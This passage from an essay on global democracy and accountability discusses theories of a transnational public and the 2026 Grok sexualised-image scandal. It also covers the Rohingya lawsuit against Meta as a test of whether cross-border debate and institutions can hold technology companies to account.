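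Miller leaves open whether a group needs a common identity, such as a shared culture, before it can develop enough solidarity. Some theorists think it does, while others think any group can develop enough by cooperating over time. Miller suggests that the answer depends on how much one expects of democracy. Someone who wants citizens to settle most questions by reasoned discussion will look for a stronger prior bond than someone who expects less.

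### Whether a global public is absent or impossible

Valentini distinguishes several possible meanings of the slogan "No global demos, no global democracy." In her view, an ideal is worth pursuing if it would be good to achieve, if nobody has shown that it is unachievable, and if people could reach it without excessive moral costs. The slogan could mean that global democracy fails any one of these conditions, or it could merely describe the present.

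The objection that there is no global demos might mean that global democracy is undesirable because no decision concerns everyone. Valentini thinks climate change, finance and trade all concern everyone on earth. She thinks this version of the objection fails even if people deserve a say only in rules that coerce them, because such rules also reach almost everywhere. They include border controls and the international rules on contracts, investment and property that settle who owns what.

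The slogan might instead mean that global democracy would not work today, which Valentini accepts. She imagines a democratic world body for climate policy voting to make polluters pay and to order the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She finds it almost unthinkable that such a vote would pass, and expects the United States would refuse to comply if it did. Limiting the body to a single issue doesn't solve the problem, because the losers would still have to accept very large sacrifices imposed by people they do not trust.

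A stronger claim is that a global demos could never exist. One argument is that voters struggle to follow even national politics. Valentini replies that parties already spare voters much of that effort, and that Greenpeace and Amnesty International spare them some of it on global questions. Members of the European Parliament have for some time voted more by party than by nationality, which suggests that politics above the state need not divide people by country. Another argument is that the world's peoples disagree too deeply about morality, but a democracy needs agreement only on some fundamentals.

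Finally, a global demos might form only in response to a global tyranny, which would be too terrible a route to take. Valentini draws this argument from remarks by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, reasoning that peoples have become publics by struggling together against a despot. She answers that common dangers such as nuclear war could also bring peoples together, as could the slow growth of international bodies that people press to become more democratic.

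She concludes that global democracy is infeasible now but still worth pursuing, with caution. Her test is lenient, since an ideal passes if nobody has proved it impossible. That suits a distant goal, but the parents in B need a remedy within a few years, so her concession that global democracy is infeasible now matters more to them than her hopes for it.

Valentini also suggests that campaigns that damage the reputations of companies and governments may help to create the conditions for democracy, because they strengthen civil society and depend on openness. On this view, holding companies to account may help people become one public, whereas the identity argument assumes that they must be one already. But she says that making weak states answer to the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund may move the world further from democracy, because rich countries may have too much influence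 over both institutions.

### How people without a common identity can reach a decision

List and Koenig-Archibugi ask whether a group could function as a democratic body, which is the performative sense of a demos. They think this takes some cohesion, which nationality may provide, but they do not require nationality itself.

Their example is the International Criminal Court, which governments negotiated in the 1990s. The governments fell into three camps, which ranked the options roughly as follows:

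| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that wanted effective prosecutions | Strong, independent court | Court under the UN Security Council | Weak court |
| States that feared the great powers | Weak court, or none | Strong, independent court | Court under the UN Security Council |
| States that wanted the Security Council in charge | Court under the UN Security Council | Weak court | Strong, independent court |

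If each camp had a third of the votes, two-thirds of voters would prefer the independent court to the one under the Security Council, two-thirds would prefer the one under the Council to a weak one, and two-thirds would prefer a weak court to the independent one. Any option could lose a vote against one of the others, so the question of what the group wants has no answer.

One way to avoid such a cycle is what List and Koenig-Archibugi call meta-agreement, in which people agree on what an issue is about but still disagree on the answer. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences can't form a cycle if everyone places the options on the same scale, has a favourite point on it, and likes options less the further they are from that point. If all the governments had asked only how strong the court should be, a court under the Security Council would have been the middle option.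 The states that feared the great powers would then have ranked it second, and it would have beaten both alternatives. They ranked it last because they were asking instead whether the great powers could use the court against them.

The governments broke the deadlock by persuasion. Supporters of an independent court held conferences with undecided states and worked with a coalition of more than 800 organisations that gave small delegations legal advice and free translations. The supporters made little use of threats or promises. In July 1998, 120 governments voted for the court's founding treaty, 7 voted against and 21 abstained.

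List and Koenig-Archibugi use governments as stand-ins for their peoples and admit that this is a crude measure. A few hundred diplomats may also find it easier to persuade one another than millions of users would. The United States and China, where almost all leading AI developers now have their headquarters, both opposed the treaty. Agreement among most of the world's governments does not bind the states a technology company has to obey.

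The example does show that how people frame an issue can divide them, as identity can. If some people treat the medicine assistant's errors as a question of safety and others treat them as a question of foreign control over health care, they may be unable to agree on a demand even if both groups are angry with the company. Campaigners can work on this kind of disagreement directly, and it is likely to change faster than national loyalty.

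### What the surveys measure

The claim that few people identify across borders rests partly on World Values Survey figures cited by Grant and Keohane, in which only 15 per cent of respondents put their continent or the world first. The figures show which attachment is strongest, but not how strong the others are.

The 38 per cent who put their nation first would include both a Kenyan who feels almost as strongly part of humanity and a neighbour who cares nothing for foreigners. The 15 per cent combines loyalty to a continent with loyalty to the world, though someone who feels European before anything else may have no interest in Asia. The surveys are also about thirty years old, and most respondents had never used the internet.

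The same figures are awkward for those who think national identity makes democracy possible. If democracy required people to put their nation first, 62 per cent of respondents would not have met the requirement, yet many of them lived in working democracies. A second or third loyalty can evidently be strong enough to support a common political life, and a question about first loyalties can't measure how strong it is.

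Polls about policy can show shared values without showing a shared identity. List and Koenig-Archibugi cite a 2007 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and WorldPublicOpinion.org that covered twelve countries in different parts of the world. A majority in each agreed that the UN Security Council should have the right to authorise military force to prevent severe human rights violations such as genocide. This is good evidence of a shared value, but it does not show that respondents would send their own country's soldiers or that they saw the victims as members of their own group.

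List and Koenig-Archibugi also point out that polls, even national ones, seldom ask questions that would reveal preferences that run in a circle. To do that, a pollster would have to ask people to rank several options. Majorities in twelve countries may agree that something should be done about atrocities and still have no coherent view of what to do.

Polls about AI should be read with the same caution. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in each of thirty countries say that governments should regulate AI more strictly. They would share a worry and perhaps a value. But some might want to protect workers, others to keep foreign companies out, and others to stop criminals from misusing the models. Nearly all might want their own government to write the rules and trust no other government to do so.

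Pollsters could get closer to measuring identity by asking people what they would give up. They could ask whether people would pay more for an assistant, or wait longer for a new version, so that its maker could test it properly in another country's language. They could also ask whether people would accept a foreign regulator's ruling against a company based in their own country. Yes answers would be evidence of concern and trust across borders, which matter more to the parents in B than whether people in A call themselves citizens of the world.

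### Whether judging a company asks less of people

Under majority rule, the losers must live under a law they opposed. Holding a company to account usually requires much less of citizens, because the company is the one that has to obey. If the regulator in A fines the company for the harm in B, nobody in A has to follow B's laws or accept being outvoted by people in B. People in A need to trust evidence from B, but they do not have to trust B's citizens with power over them. The company's shareholders and customers bear most of the cost of the fine.

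The question is also simpler. Whether a company met a standard has only two answers, so majority voting cannot produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Choosing a penalty is harder, but fines at least fall on a single scale, from nothing to enough to close the company. Many people would probably prefer one amount and like others less the further they were from it, as Black's proof requires.

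Miller defends solidarity, but his argument further supports this distinction. He argues that people with interests at stake in a decision can usually demand that the decision-makers consider those interests properly, but not that they be allowed to take part. Job applicants, for example, are entitled to a fair hearing but do not sit on the selection committee. He also accepts that states may negotiate valuable international rules that no electorate controls directly. A procedure that penalised a company for ignoring foreign children would enforce the kind of consideration he describes without requiring A and B to form one demos.

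Kuyper and Dryzek reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They think democracy is a matter of degree and depends on open argument and constant scrutiny of the powerful as much as on elections, so they count stronger accountability as one part of global democracy. They also say it matters little whether activists formally answer to anyone, provided they bring neglected arguments into the decision. That is harder to accept when campaigners claim to speak for people such as the parents in B, who may never have heard of the campaigners and could not correct them.

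Accountability still requires some people to make sacrifices for others. A fine places little burden on the people of A, but withdrawing the assistant until it is safe in every language might deprive them of a service they use every day. Kymlicka's doubts about sacrifice become more serious as the penalty places a greater burden on the public that imposes it.

Penalising a company can still make one group obey another. Suppose campaigners in country A punish a company because its model discusses abortion, and the company removes the subject from the model everywhere. Women in country B who relied on the model for information must then live with a judgement made in A, as if A had legislated for them. The company could avoid this by applying different rules in each country, but that would add to its costs, and some governments would use their local rules to censor. Shared identity matters less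 when almost everyone accepts the standard, such as not poisoning children, than when countries disagree about right and wrong.

Kymlicka proposes that citizens hold international institutions to account indirectly, by debating at home how their government should act abroad. Brock worries that such debates encourage governments to ask only what their own country stands to gain. Both points apply to the medicine assistant, because the regulator with real power over the company answers to voters in A. Those voters need to know what happened to the children and care enough to press the regulator, but they don't need to feel that they and the parents in B are one people.

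## Cross-border discourse: when people in different countries are having one debate

Voters in A cannot press their regulator about the sick children in B unless they hear about them. Once they do, they need some way to decide whom to believe, since the company and the local firm will still be blaming each other. Public debate helps because people who know something about a claim can challenge it. If the company's spokeswoman blames the local firm in A's newspapers, and a doctor in B can reply in the same newspapers with copies of the assistant's answers, the excuse may not last long.

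Debate also supplies standards. A's law may not require an assistant to be as safe in B's language as in A's, but people who argue over the case may come to expect it, much as campaigners led people to expect Nike to answer for its contractors. Debate also makes a bad reputation harder for managers to ignore. They can tolerate being despised in B as long as customers, investors and job applicants in A never find out why.

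These benefits are much weaker if each country argues separately. When newspapers in B discuss the children and newspapers in A discuss the company's latest model, the company has to win the argument only in A.

### Six assumptions that kept debate inside the state

The best-known theory of public debate comes from Habermas, who in 1962 described how private people in eighteenth-century Europe began to discuss public affairs in print and to expect governments to answer them. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that Habermas and nearly all his critics, including herself, took it for granted that such a debate happens inside one state. She calls this the Westphalian frame, after the peace of 1648 that people conventionally treat as the start of the system of sovereign states. Fraser (2007), in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere*, finds six assumptions behind it and thinks that none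 of them still holds:

1. Public opinion addresses a state that has sole control of its territory. Even powerful states now share policing, defence and criminal justice with international bodies.
2. The people debating are citizens of that state. Every country has residents who are not citizens, and people who argue across a border often have no citizenship in common.
3. They mostly debate how their state should run a national economy. Outsourcing, offshore registration and round-the-clock financial markets have put much of the economy beyond any one state's control.
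4. National newspapers and broadcasters carry the debate. They now compete with specialist outlets, global media corporations and the internet.
5. Everyone debates in one national language. Most states contain several languages, many languages cross borders, and English dominates international business and entertainment.
6. A national literature has taught readers to imagine themselves as one public. Global entertainment and visual media have taken over much of the place that novels and letters once had.

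The assumptions about media, language and literature concern whether people can talk to one another, which has become easier since Fraser wrote. Someone in Mexico can now read a Greek newspaper in machine translation on a phone. The assumptions about the state, its citizens and its economy concern whether the talk can change anything. Large obstacles to that remain, because a government may fully understand a foreign developer's announcements and still have no power over the developer. Fraser's two further conditions for change, that opinion is translated into law and that the law can be carried out, depend on institutions.

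Anti-slavery campaigners and socialists argued across borders long before the internet, and she does not claim otherwise. States' decisions have also always affected people who were not their citizens, such as those living in colonies.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

Fraser thinks public opinion is legitimate only if the debate behind it meets two conditions. The inclusiveness condition requires the debate to be open to everyone with a stake in the outcome. The parity condition requires participants to have roughly equal chances to state their views, put issues on the agenda, question what others assume and get a fair hearing. While theorists assumed that the people debating were citizens, citizenship seemed to satisfy both conditions. They argued at length about how citizens should treat one another but hardly asked who else belonged in the debate.

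Fraser proposes applying the all-affected principle directly to debate, without going through citizenship. The public for any given problem should include everyone the problem affects. Parents in A and parents in B would therefore belong to one public on the medicine assistant, whichever government they vote for.

A debate can meet one condition and fail the other. If a newspaper in A accepts comments from readers anywhere, parents in B can write in. But they would be writing in a second language, under an article whose subject an editor in A chose, and few people would read their comments. A parliamentary committee in A might treat all its witnesses equally but invite nobody from B.

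Fraser admits that no real debate, even within a single country, fully meets these conditions. The conditions are more useful for comparing debates than for passing or failing them, though someone still has to decide which shortfalls matter.

The American philosopher James Bohman sets a lower threshold that is easier to apply. In his 1999 article *International regimes and democratic governance*, he rejects the idea that everyone should have equal influence, since in any honest debate some arguments persuade people and others fail. He asks instead for equal access to influence, which means that people must be able to raise their own concerns and others must respond to their reasons. A group that loses an argument after a fair hearing has no grounds for complaint, but one that never influences anything probably does, even if nobody formally excluded it. Bohman notes that exclusion often happens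 through small things, such as who gets to speak, who interrupts and who changes the subject.

Bohman also thinks a debate needs an audience that can respond. Nobody controls the world's capital markets, so a person harmed by them has no one to persuade. International institutions with little power to enforce decisions can still help by giving people somewhere to take a complaint.

### What researchers found in European newspapers

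Neither Fraser nor Bohman explains how to tell from newspaper coverage whether people in two countries are having the same debate. Scholars of the European Union needed a test for this because they wanted to know whether the Union had a public to answer to. In 2000 the sociologist Klaus Eder and the political scientist Cathleen Kantner proposed a fairly loose one. People in different countries take part in one debate if they discuss the same issues, at the same time and in similar terms. They can do this in different languages and newspapers, so the test does not require the common language whose absence troubled Grimm.

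Other researchers add that speakers must answer one another across borders. Otherwise, people in ten countries could have the same argument about fuel prices without knowing about the debates elsewhere.

People who believe Europe has a shared public debate find their best evidence in the Haider case. In February 2000 Austria's conservatives formed a government with Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party, and the other fourteen EU governments reduced their diplomatic relations with Austria. Marianne van de Steeg's 2006 article *Does a public sphere exist in the European Union?* compared newspaper coverage from several countries and found that papers in different member states interpreted the affair in much the same ways. Their disagreements, such as whether Europe should defend shared values or stay out of a member's elections, were within countries rather than between them.

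Stefanie Sifft and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in 2007 after analysing leading newspapers in five EU member states from 1982 to 2003. The newspapers paid more attention over time to what EU institutions were doing, but exchange between the countries did not increase to a similar extent. French and German readers, for instance, might both learn more about Brussels without learning more about each other's arguments. The researchers called this pattern segmented Europeanization.

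In *Who inhabits the European public sphere?*, also from 2007, the political scientist Ruud Koopmans examined who gets to speak in public debate. He used about 20,000 political claims, such as demands, criticisms and proposals, which his project had coded from 28 newspapers in seven countries between 1990 and 2002. Governments and other executive bodies gained most when debate became European. Parliaments and parties did worse, and civil society groups hardly appeared. This bias was greater in more strongly European debates.

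These results conflict less than they seem to, because Van de Steeg studied a scandal around a notorious figure, while Sifft and colleagues studied twenty years of ordinary coverage. A scandal may well produce one debate for a few months among countries that otherwise ignore each other's arguments. All three studies used newspapers from before social media, and they show what journalists printed rather than what readers thought. The countries they covered share a parliament and a court, except for Switzerland in Koopmans's sample, which deals with both constantly. Countries that share only a technology company are likely to have less of a common debate.

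If that is right, a scandal over an AI product should produce intense shared attention, with governments speaking the most, followed by separate national arguments. The 2026 dispute over sexualised images made with Grok is a good test because it began in many countries within days and concerned conduct that almost nobody defends.

### The Grok images, January to December 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Musk also owns X, formerly Twitter, where Grok has an account. In May 2025, reports appeared of people using Grok to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis or lingerie, and by late December such requests had become a trend on X. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, where the women could see them. Some users asked for pictures of children.

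Several groups tried to count the images. The Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics examined posts from the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports its findings that just over half of the images showed people in minimal clothing and about 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Guessing ages from pictures is error-prone, but even a much lower number would be serious.

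Governments reacted quickly. On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors. On 5 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gave X four days to explain itself. X restricted Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers on 9 January, but other users could still make the pictures elsewhere on X and in Grok's own app. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. On 14 January the company said Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing on X.

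| Place | What the authorities did | Main ground | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Human rights, dignity and citizens' safety online | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Sexually explicit content | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Laws on child pornography and cybercrime | Restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove some tools |
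| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | X's duty to protect people in the UK from illegal content | No provisional finding by mid-October |
| European Union | Opened an investigation of X in late January | Large platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks | Investigation still open |
| France | Searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Criminal law | Musk missed a hearing in April, and prosecutors carried on |
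| Canada | Investigated through its privacy commissioner | Privacy law | Found in June that Grok had broken the law |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November | Consumer protection law | Cases just begun |

Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and in the most serious cases a court could order internet providers to block X (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By October Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not said whether it thought X had broken the law. It had also said in January that it could not investigate the creation of images in Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots.

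The European Commission was no quicker. It is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest ones to report on the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X has filed three annual risk reports and that none of them mentions Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, whether Grok is seen as part of X or as a related system. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has fined only X and the online shops Temu and AliExpress under the law, and X's fine was for an earlier matter, not Grok.

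The scandal had more effect on future rules. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) traces the ban directly to Grok. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

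Eleven months after the scandal broke, the company had changed its product several times and legislators had changed the law, but neither the EU nor Britain had penalised the company for what happened in January.

### One debate or several

The Grok case easily meets the European test's criteria on issue and timing. Within about two weeks, officials in Europe, Asia and North America were discussing the same pictures from the same chatbot.

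They also described the wrong in similar terms. Ministers and regulators objected to sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. X accepted this standard. On the day Virginia and Oregon sued, its official safety account called such material abominable, as Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026) reported in Mexico.

People first disagreed about who was to blame. The company said malicious users had deliberately bypassed its protections. Virginia's attorney general, whose lawsuit Rankin (2026) covered for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, said the company had removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users. This argument was much the same everywhere, and a reader in Mexico City could follow it as well as one in Richmond, Virginia.

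The terms differed far more on what to do and who had the right to do it. Indonesia's communications minister spoke of dignity and human rights. Ofcom asked whether X had followed the procedures in a British statute, and the American states said that a business had misled its consumers. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, was talking about abused women and children when he mentioned a possible ban on X. His critics treated the ban as a matter of free speech. An American congresswoman, Anna Paulina Luna, called for sanctions against Britain, and Musk accused the government of wanting an excuse for censorship.

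American and European officials had a similar exchange in September over the earlier fine. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have an EU court cancel the fine. A department official accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a sovereign right to make laws to protect its citizens. The American objection is odd, since X has an office in Paris, which police had searched seven months before. But the two officials were answering each other, unlike most participants in the Grok dispute.

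Governments dealt mostly with the company and much less with one another. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, then lifted the block after receiving assurances from the company. Japan's government summoned X's Japanese subsidiary and waited for a reply, and Ofcom negotiated restrictions for Britain. The governments all focused on the same company, much as the European newspapers in the study by Sifft and colleagues all watched the same institutions in Brussels.

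The Grok dispute was therefore one scandal that set off several national debates. People in many countries judged the images the same way at the same time, but they argued separately over the remedy, and direct exchange took place mainly among British, European and American politicians and Musk. This conclusion is based on what officials did and said, and officials have to speak in the terms of their own law. Comparing editorials and readers' letters, as van de Steeg compared newspapers, might reveal more common ground.

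The separate debates still had some effect. X announced its main restriction twelve days after the French ministers acted, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok and California was opening an inquiry. No one can say which of these mattered most, but when five governments condemn the same conduct, that may be enough to make a company act quickly, even if the governments aren't talking to each other.

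The debate was less effective at ensuring that the action worked. Each government judged the company's promises separately, and several dropped their measures within weeks. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting such images. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cited a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented. The restrictions also varied by country. After talks with Ofcom, the company stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool, because the British law protects only people in the UK.

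### English, spokespeople and short memories

Fraser objects that English favours global elites and people from English-speaking former colonies, so opinion that forms in English cannot stand for everyone. Translation helps people outside the English-speaking world follow a debate more than it helps them shape it. Newspapers reported the Grok case in Greek, German and Spanish, and some did their own research. Mexico's *El Universal* monitored requests to Grok in January and found that 30 to 60 users a minute were asking it to put women in bikinis. Reuters had counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes on 2 January, or about ten a minute. The gap may come from different days or methods, and comparing the two counts might have shown whether the practice was spreading. But someone who reads only English would have come across the Reuters count far more easily.

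Another objection is that campaign groups speak for people who never chose them. The Get Grok Gone coalition asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their stores, though the women in the pictures had not voted for this and some of them may have used X for their work. The objection is stronger against demands than against evidence. The accuracy of an image count doesn't depend on who made it, and others can check the method. Removing an app would affect everyone who uses it, so it matters whether the groups demanding this have asked the victims what they want.

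Some victims spoke for themselves. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June over fake sexualised images of herself. They had the advantage of living in countries with well-funded courts and newspapers that the company's managers read. An Indonesian student whose classmates made such images of her would have depended largely on her government to speak for her, and it dealt with Grok as a whole, not her pictures in particular. By Bohman's test, the teenagers and the MP had access to influence, because the company would have to reply to them in court.

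Public attention to the images was most intense in January, and a company can often wait until people lose interest. Formal proceedings partly counter this because they produce news on their own timetable. Ofcom's October update, the lawsuits in November and the EU ban in December each brought Grok back into the papers. Journalists also checked again in June. But this attention follows each country's institutions, so it revives the debate in one country at a time, and none of these revivals was as widely shared as the January debate.

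### When the company on trial owns the channel

Fraser wrote in 2007 that large, profit-driven media companies were not much interested in checking transnational power. Musk's position in 2026 was more unusual, because his network, X, was both where the images appeared and one of the main places where people argued about them. Women used X to complain about pictures that Grok had made there. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* quotes a post on X in which Ofcom announced its investigation of the platform.

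A company that owns the channel can defend its conduct to the public without going through journalists. X used its own account to defend itself in November, while xAI had answered reporters' questions in January with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". The company was speaking constantly, but no longer in a forum where someone could ask a follow-up question. In Bohman's terms, critics could speak and still get no response to their reasons.

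A network's owner also decides how posts are ranked and which accounts stay open, and it holds the records that would show whether it had treated its critics fairly. Whatever X may have done to individual posts, the scandal still became widely known, because newspapers, broadcasters and rival networks carried the story and governments had their own ways to speak. Unfair treatment is a greater danger for people who have no other outlet, such as a woman with two hundred followers who wants to show what Grok did to her photograph.

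Other leading AI developers are in a similar position. Google, which owns the largest search engine and YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both build AI models. Developers without a social network still make assistants that people use to look up the news, including news about the developer. Bias in an assistant's answers would be harder to detect than bias in a newspaper, because each reader gets a different answer in private.

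Much of the misuse of Grok happened in public replies on X, so AI Forensics, Reuters and *El Universal* could count requests or pictures without the company's help. They could not count private use in the same way. *El Universal* warned that its count left out requests made in private chats. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items that people had made with Grok outside X, and almost a tenth appeared to show very young people in sexual situations. If the abuse had happened only in Grok's separate app, most of the people in the pictures would never have known about it, and newspapers would have had very little to count.

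## Institutions: turning public opinion into consequences

The outcry over Grok led to a new European law, but neither the EU nor Britain imposed a penalty in the first eleven months. Fraser's two tests of effective public opinion help to show where an outcry stalls. The translation condition requires the opinion that people form in debate to become binding law, and the law then to direct what officials do. The capacity condition requires those officials to be able to carry out the public's wishes, including by restraining private companies.

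In the case of the medicine assistant, each country meets only one of the two conditions. B's parliament could respond to the parents by making foreign companies liable for bad medical advice, but its officials could not make this company pay. A's regulator could make the company pay, but it does not answer to the parents.

Fraser observes that theorists who assumed public debate took place within a state hardly noticed the capacity condition. She wants both new transnational public powers and transnational publics that can hold them to account. Without such a public, a world regulator for AI would be another distant authority. She does not describe what the new powers would look like, and her two conditions do not strictly require a world body. If courts in A heard the parents from B and made the company pay, existing institutions would meet both conditions in that case.

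### Seven ways to impose a cost

Grant and Keohane list the mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics. The judge and the cost are different in each.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Whom they judge | Cost of a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Their subordinates | Lost pay, promotion or job |
| Supervisory | States | International organisations and their heads | Less freedom to act, loss of office |
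| Fiscal | Funding bodies | The organisations they fund | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | Officials and agencies | Anything from reduced powers to criminal penalties |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Firms and governments | Lost sales, and scarcer or dearer capital |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Lost cooperation and support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | People and agencies | Lost prestige |

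The first four kinds depend mainly on delegated power, while the last three let outsiders take part. Market and reputational pressure are the main kinds that a company faces abroad, and Grant and Keohane think they are stronger for consumer brands and media companies than for firms that few people have heard of. An outsourcing firm that reviews violent posts for Facebook has far less reputation to lose than Facebook, which is one reason campaigners try to hold Facebook responsible for the contractor's conduct.

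Market pressure also depends on users being able to withhold something the company values. Facebook earns its money from advertisers, so it loses very little when an Ethiopian user deletes the app. *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance* argues more generally that people differ greatly in their ability to influence platforms through markets, criticism or consultation, and that giving outside groups a larger role would therefore probably make participation more unequal.

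Reputational penalties can also fall on a company that has been wrongly accused. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an oil installation, at sea, alleging that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount. A court would have had to establish the amount before imposing a penalty. Grant and Keohane add that the abuses that attract publicity are not necessarily the worst ones.

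They conclude that international bodies such as the World Bank are generally more accountable than firms, because states supervise and fund them. But their article also cites a 2003 One World Trust study that rated seven campaign groups, six firms and five international bodies on eight criteria, including complaint procedures and access to information, and found no significant difference between the three types. The sample was small, though, and a company can have an excellent complaint procedure that never has consequences for it.

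Grant and Keohane think information is the easiest part of accountability to improve and sanctions the hardest, because only the powerful can impose them. They also note that there is no working global system of tort law, under which injured people could sue for compensation.

### Whether a sovereign has to come first

If sanctions are the weak point, one remedy is a world authority strong enough to impose them. Thomas Nagel thinks that full demands of justice arise only under institutions that claim the right to impose decisions by force, so global justice would require a global sovereign. *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime* (Ella, 2023) quotes his claim that within states "illegitimacy preceded legitimacy". Unjust regimes first concentrated power, which their subjects could then contest. Grant and Keohane's example of seventeenth-century England fits this order, since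 the Crown already held power when Parliament gained power over it by controlling its money.

Applied to AI, Nagel's argument suggests accepting a strong regulator even if the United States and China design it to suit themselves, in the hope that other countries gain a say in it later. The history he relies on shows that some unjust regimes became democratic, but not that all of them do or that there is no other route to democracy. A regulator designed by the countries where the companies are based might spend its early decades protecting those companies from everyone else.

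Kate and Terry Macdonald, who study global governance, reply that a company can have public power without being sovereign. It has such power if its decisions shape many people's lives, whether or not it can send police to enforce them. For people to contest this power, the roles of those who hold it must be stable and visible, so that outsiders know whom to blame and can return to the same company if it breaks a promise. The Macdonalds' evidence comes largely from the garment and coffee trades.

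These requirements are much easier to meet than Nagel's, but they don't specify who will impose the penalty. Companies can also change their roles faster than states can, by replacing a contractor or closing an office. In practice, some government usually has to keep the roles stable and visible, for example by making companies disclose who works for them. Governments have more power to do this than Nagel's argument implies. *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance* argues that state regulation creates corporate power, so states can alter that power by changing their laws.

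Theorists also disagree about whether institutions need a shared identity and a common debate before they can work, or help to create them. *Pathways to global democracy?* (2013) argues that sceptics compare the world with an idealised national democracy. Real democracies have survived in very unfavourable conditions, and the article draws on work about Northern Ireland, where people disagree about which country they should belong to. Institutions there have worked without a common national identity, but lack of trust has made them unstable, and they have collapsed several times when one side walked out. A court is less vulnerable to walkouts because it can sit without the defendant's goodwill, but it needs political support once its rulings hurt somebody powerful.

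### Suing at home: Facebook and the Rohingya

People harmed by a foreign company have no world court to hear their claims, but they have four main options. They can sue in the company's home country, sue in their own, rely on the rules that a large market imposes on companies doing business there, or appeal to international standards that carry no legal penalty. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, have tried the first and the last.

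In August 2017 Myanmar's army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported the following year that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. A report commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. These findings establish that the company neglected a serious danger, but not how much of the violence was caused by posts on Facebook, which the UN mission said needed independent investigation.

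In 2021 a Rohingya woman using the name Jane Doe 1 sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in California, seeking at least $150 billion on behalf of a large group of victims. The complaint alleged that phones in Myanmar came with Facebook already installed, and that users could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. It also blamed Facebook's ranking system. If someone posts a recipe and then an invented story about a Rohingya plot, the story attracts more angry reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people and the author learns to write more like it.

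No court examined whether these allegations were true. The trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. Section 230, a 1996 American law, prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users post. The judges held that ranking posts counts as publishing.

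The plaintiffs had asked the court to apply Myanmar's law on this point instead. California's rules required the judges to compare the two countries' interests. They accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting people from attacks, but found it "insufficiently incorporated into the positive law of the country". The plaintiffs' own expert could find no Myanmar case about a social media company. This reasoning is hard on people in the Rohingya's position, because it makes their claim depend on laws passed by a state they accuse of genocide.

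The part of the claim about the lack of a Burmese reporting tool might have survived Section 230, because in 2025 the same court had allowed a claim about a platform's system for reporting posts to go ahead. But the plaintiffs' lawyers mentioned the missing tool only once in their opening brief, and the judges ruled that they had given up the argument.

All three judges wrote that earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far, and two urged a larger panel to reconsider. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) considers the facts a straightforward case for immunity. After the April ruling, only a larger panel or the Supreme Court could revive the suit. Section 230 covers information that others provide, so a company whose AI assistant itself writes the wrong dose would have a weaker claim to its protection.

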